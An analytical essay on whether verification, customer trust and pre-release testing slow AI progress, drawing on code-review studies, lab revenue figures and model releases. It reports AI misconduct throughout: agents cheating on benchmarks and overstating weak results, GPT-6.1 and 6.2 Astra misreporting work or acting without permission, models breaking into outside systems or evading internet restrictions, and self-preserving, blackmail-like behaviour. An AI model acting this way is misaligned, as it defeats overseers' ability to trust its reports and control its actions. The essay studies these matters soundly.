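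### The time it takes to check

Suppose a job takes 80 hours to do and another 20 hours to check. AI that works ten times as fast cuts the 80 hours to 8, but somebody still has to spend 20 hours checking the result.

| | Doing the job | Checking it | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1x |
| AI ten times as fast | 8 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours | 3.6x |
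| AI instant | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 5x |
| AI ten times as fast, checking time halved | 8 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours | 5.6x |
| AI ten times as fast, no checking | 8 hours | 0 hours | 8 hours | 12.5x |

Suppose a research project takes 80 hours of work and 20 hours of checking. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours. Halving the checking time would then save 10 of those hours, while making the AI instant would save only 8. Before AI, halving the checking time would have saved 10 hours out of 100. The part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI can do only half of a project's tasks, the limit is 2x.

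Checking matters even more when agents work in parallel. A researcher with 40 hours a week for checking can approve two of these jobs a week, even if they run 200 agents. If each check took half as long, they could approve four. Researchers at OpenAI already run agents in parallel. Infobae reports that in October 2026 each of them ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times, two-thirds of them had four or more agents running at once.

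### Code review

The best measurements come from ordinary software companies, where programmers usually review each other's changes before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been accepted.

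The researchers used records of 196,212 pull requests to compare each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

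By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved code without comment. Even so, developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes or have to make more fixes after merging.

This company doubled its output despite a shortage of reviewers by letting AI do much of the reviewing and accepting more work that no colleague had looked at. The flat rate of reversals is reassuring, but it doesn't count faults that nobody noticed. Faults could also be harder to catch in research than in product code, because customers complain about a broken feature, while a wrong conclusion from an experiment can go unnoticed until somebody relies on it.

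Elsewhere, agents' work does seem to wait for people. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* cites an analysis of 8.1 million pull requests by LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring engineers' work. A quarter of agent-written pull requests waited at least 17.6 hours before anyone started reviewing them, compared with 3.4 hours for those written without AI. Only 33% of AI pull requests were in the product within 30 days, against 84% of manual ones. Some of that gap could be because reviewers rightly rejected poor code.

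The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Review can't have been a hard limit, since METR still found in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### Research that needs judgement

People at AI companies also spend time guiding agents before there is anything to check. In OpenAI's September 2026 data, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. If the job in the example needed five hours of guidance on top of the 20 hours of checking, the speedup would fall from 3.6x to 3x.

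OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. People there still decide which results to pursue. According to Infobae, some of them complained in November about "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone tries it at a larger scale. Even so, in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

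Mother Jones reports that, despite all this work by agents, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement, on a measure similar to the one METR used at Anthropic. Slow checking could be part of the reason, but so could a shortage of compute, which OpenAI also describes as a limit.

An Anthropic index put the share of AI research that Claude "leads", rather than assists with, at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, which could mean anything from close reading to a quick approval. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a more limited role for AI in October, with human researchers in control and much of the acceleration coming from AI as an assistant.

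The same article reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That speedup seems hard to achieve with thorough checking. In the example, it would leave just over eight hours for the whole job, but checking alone takes 20 hours. The employees' work may be easier to check, they may skip some of the checking, or they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

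A more direct test is to give an agent a whole research project and have experts judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

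One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

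Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the scores were so low that a little bias wouldn't change the conclusion.

Better oversight would not have saved these projects. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They needed better research judgement, which faster checks can't provide. Faster checks would only have let a laboratory abandon the projects sooner. That could still save a good deal of time, because experts need days to grade open-ended research in depth, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

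### Can AI do the checking?

If AI can review papers as well as write them, the 20 hours of checking could shrink too. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a research programme in which AI agents write economics papers on the effects of government policies. Its creators used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of these papers. It found errors in all of them, and at least one severe error in 842. Separately, AI models and a human reviewer found a grave error in one in ten papers that leading economics journals had accepted. The two checks used different methods, so the error rates aren't directly comparable. Few teams of economists could have read 1,000 papers that closely, and a laboratory with a similar verifier could discard a lot of bad work before a person looked at it.

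The article also describes an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda on papers in economic theory. He found that AI makes it easier to test a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one. Suppose a reviewer spends half of the 20 hours looking for possible flaws and half testing them. AI that does the testing instantly would halve the checking time, which gives the 5.6x speedup in the table. A much larger speedup would require AI that can also find possible flaws.

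Research on scalable oversight could help with this, though companies also have commercial reasons to build better reviewers.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also speed up safety research, at least where a program can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model with each method for about half an hour and checked how it scored.

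The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that help on all of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents.

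The agents' top methods improved the hidden scores for all ten behaviours. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released one on the ten behaviours, though that doesn't show it was as well aligned in other ways.

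The researchers asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas for the same money. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

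The agents didn't always play fair. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and left those runs out of the results.

Automation worked in this study because people had already built good tests. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark didn't find methods that worked more widely, so people still had to choose a varied set of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast these tasks with scalable oversight, which has no simple score to optimise. AI may therefore make known faults easier to fix, which would lower the alignment tax, but help people less in judging the research that is hardest to check.

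### Delegating without checking

The opposite view is that weak oversight won't slow laboratories down because they won't wait for it. In the example, a laboratory that skips the check gets a 12.5x speedup instead of 3.6x. Skipping it can be reasonable for a company that considers only its own time. If one job in ten contains an error, skipping a 20-hour check saves time on average unless each missed error later causes more than 200 hours of delay. A company might leave harm to people outside it out of this calculation.

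People already accept a lot of AI work without a colleague's review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of the pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People other than the author reviewed these less often than the rest, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

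The review rate fell below 30% for a group that the paper calls "fleet operators". But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, when the researchers detected no AI-written code, so agents aren't the only reason that this group's work goes unreviewed. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

Outside software, the evidence is weaker. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after only about a third of their requests, though more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. Tech Trenches cites a survey by the software company Glean in which 41% of 6,000 workers said they sometimes hand in AI-generated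 work they couldn't explain. Tech Trenches could find no measurement of how much AI work goes completely unread.

Skipping checks is most dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a company could use AI to work out whether its next model is safe and get a convincing answer that contains a serious error. Neither people nor other AI systems notice the error, so the company goes ahead with false confidence. The paper distinguishes this from sabotage by the AI and from failure to find any solution. Knowing that it had no solution would give the company a reason to stop, but an unnoticed error doesn't slow it down.

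Competition could make this more likely. IFP, a Washington think tank, warned in August 2026 that automating AI research could reduce human oversight, and that competitive pressure might lead companies to invest in capability instead of better monitoring. It also said that progress on work with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Companies would then have the most output to review where AI does the work well, and the output would be least reliable where people find it hard to review.

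Unchecked errors can still slow research later, when other experiments build on false results, but by then the laboratory may have trained or released another model. The effect of better oversight on speed depends on what the laboratory would otherwise have done. If it would have checked everything by hand, halving the checking time raises its speedup from 3.6x to 5.6x. If it would have checked nothing, adding the quicker check lowers its speedup from 12.5x to 5.6x, unless the errors it catches would have delayed research by more than the checks do.

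## Does distrust limit adoption and the money for compute?

Customers have to check an AI system's work too, and those who don't trust it may not buy it. If enough of them hold back, AI companies earn less, buy fewer chips and improve their models more slowly. Safety work that made AI more trustworthy would then speed up progress by raising sales. The step in this argument with the least evidence is that trust increases adoption.

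### Who buys AI and who holds back

Large companies have taken up AI quickly. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 had spent that much. OpenAI had over two million business customers in August, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

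Customers also tend to buy more once they have tried the product. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which, taken at face value, means existing customers were spending nine times as much as before. That would be surprising if working with AI agents had generally destroyed people's trust in them.

These figures describe buyers, so they can't show why other companies don't buy. A Fortune 500 company can also spend $100,000 a year on AI, less than it might pay one software engineer, and still keep AI out of most of its work.

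Distrust is hard to separate from cost. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs the company $60, and AI does it for $5. If the employee then spends 45 minutes checking the result, the total is $50 and the company saves only $10. If a 15-minute check is enough, the total is $20 and the company saves $40. A manager who rejects AI in the first case might cite cost, although $45 of the $50 pays for checking.

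A company that hasn't trained its staff or reorganised their work may also get poor results from a good model and conclude that the model is unreliable. Asking managers why they hold back therefore wouldn't reliably separate distrust from a lack of skills. A better test would be to offer similar companies the same model at the same price, and promise some of them compensation for its errors. If the companies promised compensation bought much more than the others, distrust was holding them back. Giving another group free training would show how much a lack of skills matters.

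The evidence so far is only indirect, and most of it concerns price and quality. OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Pinterest cut the cost of some operations by more than 92% by switching to open models trained on its own data, according to Ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026: customers disliked three of its Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, demand may dip in the summer, and Anthropic's Fable model had a problem with data retention. Only the data retention problem is plainly about trust, though some customers who disliked the Opus models may have found them unreliable.

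### Revenue in a year of accidents

Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its revenue is much better documented than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures mostly come from unnamed people who have seen its finances. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was $16.3 billion.

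| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | $5.5 billion | About $14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Growth over the year | 12x | Almost 3x |
| Source of the figures | Company filing, unaudited for 2026's third quarter | Unnamed sources |

The OpenAI column uses the $10 billion in quarterly revenue reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its 2025 figure is calculated from the reported growth. The two columns aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so this difference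 could account for a good part of its lead.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a full year, is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion in late September. But OpenAI reportedly told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, so the higher figure may have been a projection. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), it was still about $50 billion two months later. The firmest public figure is the 70% growth in annualised revenue in the third quarter, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reported in November.

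OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that quarter. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Both companies still increased their revenue by nearly half in three months. Brockman credited OpenAI's recovery partly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating more than any other public model. These results suggest that having reason to distrust AI did not stop customers from paying for it.

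Growth did slow afterwards at OpenAI, and had already slowed at Anthropic, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Customers might have needed time to react to the accidents, but most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so they can cut their spending quickly. The Wall Street Journal attributed OpenAI's flat autumn sales mainly to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, according to Eastmoney's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026).

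A more convincing reply is that the accidents mostly affected outsiders, while sales are concentrated in work where customers can catch errors quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI partly because of its popular coding tool. Programmers can check code by running and testing it. An agent that sometimes cheats is still worth paying for if users discard most of its bad work within minutes.

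If this is right, distrust will limit sales more as the companies move into other fields. OpenAI now sells a version of ChatGPT that helps investment banks produce financial models and research notes. An error in a financial model can go unnoticed until somebody has lost money. If a model sold well to programmers but slowly to banks at a similar price, that would be better evidence of distrust than anything in the overall revenue figures.

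A shortage of chips could also hide the effect of distrust on sales. In its filing, Anthropic describes a situation in which "customer demand exceeds available compute" (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026)). Suppose a company has enough chips to serve 100 customers and 120 want to buy. If ten leave because they don't trust its models, it still sells everything it can. More trust would raise its revenue only if the extra demand let it charge more. Competition limits how much it can charge, and Anthropic's prices have been falling. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026)).

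Some safety work directly reduces sales. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. If it had refused all of them from the start, it would have lost roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, unless other customers had used the freed compute. At the third quarter's growth rate, Anthropic's revenue rises by 5% to 7% in about two weeks.

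### Who pays for the chips?

Anthropic's customers already cover its compute costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $17 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, its ordinary business generated $6.6 billion in cash. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

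OpenAI depends on investors much more. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion more than it brings in this year and $40 billion more next year. Ynet gives its forecast revenue as $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Adding revenue and cash burn gives a rough estimate of total spending:

| | Revenue | Cash burn | Share of spending that revenue covers |
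|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $45 billion | 44% |
| 2027, as OpenAI forecasts | $105 billion | $40 billion | 72% |

OpenAI's 2027 revenue forecast looks ambitious, since annualised revenue had stopped growing at $50 billion and fourth-quarter revenue was nearly 20% below the company's projections. If 2027 revenue were also 20% below forecast, OpenAI would be $21 billion short. Unless investors made up the difference, it would have to cut total spending by about 14%.

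Investors may do the opposite, because they base how much they invest partly on revenue. Weak sales can therefore reduce a company's investment as well as its revenue. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic could be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors, then reduced its target to $20 billion and was still struggling to raise it in early December.

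Investors seem less worried about safety. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models might show "self-preserving behaviors", including some "resembling blackmail". Anthropic then sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock market launch on record, plus $26 billion to chip and cloud companies, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Some investors may have stayed away because of the risks, but Anthropic still raised more than it had first planned.

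Revenue will matter more as the bills grow. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and expects to incur $447.5 billion of this before December 2030. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sales added about $105 billion. If Anthropic spent this money on nothing else, it would cover 56% of the costs due by then. The remaining $196 billion, or a little under $50 billion a year, has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. The $895 billion total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)).

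Extra revenue takes time to turn into extra compute. Epoch AI argues that investors will put money in, wait to see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to spend perhaps ten times as much. Each round takes longer as projects get bigger. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but spending around $300 billion may require new chip factories that take four or five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing at 2.2x a year, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

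Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller, because xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days and investors might find ways to judge a model's value before it goes on sale. A company can also rent existing chips at short notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. But renting mostly moves chips from one user to another, so it can speed up one company without giving the whole field more compute.

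These delays weaken the case that distrust will affect a takeoff in the next year or two. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, AI companies will develop it largely on chips they have already ordered. Sales lost in 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available in 2028 and later.

### From compute to capability

How much a shortage of money would slow AI depends on what compute contributes to progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for this. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and that new ideas may get harder to find.

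In this model, algorithms can't keep improving at a steady rate unless experiment compute keeps growing. After a while, the two settle into a fixed ratio:

growth of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth of experiment compute

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues take λ/β to be about 0.95, so doubling experiment compute eventually makes algorithms nearly twice as efficient. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, and the rule becomes

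growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how much the time horizon grows when only training compute increases. The estimate is 0.454, so training a model with 10% more compute makes its time horizon about 4% longer. Better algorithms roughly double the effect. Since γ and λ/β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

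Suppose compute growth slows from 3x a year to 2x. On a log scale, the growth rate falls by 37% (from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln 2 = 0.69), so time horizons would also grow 37% more slowly. If they had been doubling every four months, they would now double every 6.3 months. A milestone six doublings away would arrive after 38 months instead of 24.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The researchers call the projection mainly illustrative.

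They checked one part of the theory with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, each doubling of compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But they inferred most of these time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off a little among the largest models, and allowing for this lengthened the projected delays, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon.

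The theory's most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers matter too. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of time horizons by 45% rather than 50%. With the same numbers, and staff growing 1.6x a year, slowing compute growth from 3x to 2x a year would reduce it by about 31% rather than 37%. The difference is small, but this version still leaves out AI that does research. Whitfill and colleagues say their rule no longer holds once AI can drive an explosion through better software alone.

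Progress since 2025 suggests that growth in compute doesn't fully explain the growth in time horizons. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, the two grew at nearly the same rate, and time horizons doubled every seven months. The more recent doubling time of four months means growth of 8x a year, so by their rule compute should have been growing about that fast. Josh You estimates that spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If the same money also buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, compute is growing about 6x a year at Anthropic and 4.5x at OpenAI. Some of the faster progress probably came from new training methods or from AI's own contribution to research. A shortage of money would slow these sources of progress less than the rule predicts, although researchers still need compute to test new ideas.

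### What lost sales would cost

The figures above give a rough idea of how much trust could matter to a company like OpenAI. Suppose it meets its 2027 forecast, its compute rises and falls in line with its total spending, and that compute normally grows 3x a year:

| Lasting change in revenue | Change in spending | When compute reaches a given level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 7% higher | 3 weeks earlier |
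| 50% lower, investors pay the same | 36% lower | 5 months later |
| 50% lower, investors stop paying | 64% lower | 11 months later |

Even a collapse in sales would delay compute by less than a year if growth then continued at its old rate. A 10% gain in sales from better safety work would bring compute forward by only three weeks. Some of the sales one company lost would go to its competitors, so the effect on the whole field would be smaller.

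Distrust would delay progress far more if it reduced compute growth year after year. That could happen if AI companies ran out of customers whose work is easy to check. Coding might support rapid growth for a few years, but the companies would eventually need much larger markets to keep tripling their compute every year, probably including work where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice. If distrust kept them out of those markets and compute growth fell from 3x to 2x a year, Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies that a time horizon due in two years would arrive 14 months late, and one due in five years would arrive almost three years late.

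## Does testing before release slow progress or only public access?

A company can't sell a finished model while testing it, but its own researchers may already be using it. Testing can therefore delay public access without slowing the company's research. It does slow research if the researchers have to wait for the model too, or if the delay uses up much money, staff time or compute.

### How long do models wait?

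Companies rarely publish the date on which they finish a model or first let their staff use it. Some dates are known:

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public release | Known gap | How much of the gap was testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | March 2023 | 7 months | Unknown, but about six months went on alignment and testing together |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026 (announcement) | 6 weeks | Unknown |
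| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 (already in use) | 3 September 2026 (first customers) | At least 33 days | Probably most of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 (in testing) | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | No release | Tests ended the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI gave the dates for GPT-4 when it released the model. The dates for Mythos Preview come second-hand, from a footnote by the AI Futures Project. Astra's first date marks only the earliest public sign that staff were using it. On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which presents Astra's solutions to long-standing problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* describes how people then worked with Astra to turn its arguments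 into papers and computer-checked proofs. That work must have taken some time, so Astra was in use before August.

The gaps are hard to compare because GPT-4's is measured from the end of training and the others from the start of internal use. These gaps may also be shorter than usual. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. Staff at both companies were using unreleased models in the autumn of 2026.

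The gap between training and release also includes work unrelated to safety, such as setting prices and finding enough chips to serve customers. Some of the safety work would have happened anyway. For example, GPT-4's six months of pre-release work included RLHF, which made the model more useful as well as safer.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra's release best shows how long safety work can delay a model. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it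 can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. All of OpenAI's earlier models were at least one level lower.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses some work on new Astra model on cyber concerns* quotes Sam Altman as saying the company needed "a little longer to do this safely". The first customers got Astra 27 days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. Safety work therefore probably accounts for most of the known 27-day gap, though even without it Astra might not have been ready for sale on 7 August.

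OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fast Company Middle East adds that OpenAI left Astra off by default for large companies, which had to switch it on for their staff. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Some customers therefore waited longer than a single release date suggests, and the cybersecurity specialists who wanted the full model waited longest.

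The safety work delayed Astra, but it also improved the model's alignment. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This restraint is also useful to researchers who want to let an agent work unsupervised. But OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the last few weeks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, however, that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation.

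### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done, continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

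According to Mint, Jain also said that GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence is valuable in an agent that does research, so the decision may have kept a real gain in ability from the public.

It is less clear that the decision denied the gain to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports Jain's explanation that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. OpenAI also reportedly kept the base model for further training, in which case it didn't waste the compute used for pretraining.

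OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October as planned, its cancellation delayed progress in publicly available models by less than two months. The replacement had a similar fault, as it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

The cancelled release's effect on research is hard to isolate because OpenAI had just halted training and much other work on its most capable models, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Mint notes that this agent was not GPT-6.1, so any research lost to that halt did not result from cancelling the release.

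### Why a late release may not slow research

In December 2026, ChinaTalk argued that if American laboratories kept building new models but held them back longer for safety tests, capabilities would keep growing at the same speed. It therefore did not count longer testing as pacing, meaning a deliberate delay to the development of more capable AI. Pacing would require limits on what goes into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research.

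The dates for Astra support this argument. By 28 August, six days before any customer had the current version, OpenAI was again running a large round of reinforcement learning for future versions. It planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6, so it must have been developing GPT-6.1 while still preparing GPT-6 for release.

Laboratories can also use a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and those surveyed in April thought it made them about four times as productive. Even if they overestimated, Anthropic was using the model for research before outsiders had heard of it. Axios reports that other AI models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's Astra. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for such work if its own rules allow it.

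A rule that covers only release could widen the gap between the best models inside laboratories and the best public ones. Suppose a laboratory normally has a model for one month before releasing it, and a new rule adds five months of tests. If internal use is unrestricted, its researchers can work with AI up to six months ahead of anything the public has seen. Competition and the need for revenue limit how long companies will want to hold models back. Altman has argued against reserving powerful models for a small group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

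### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

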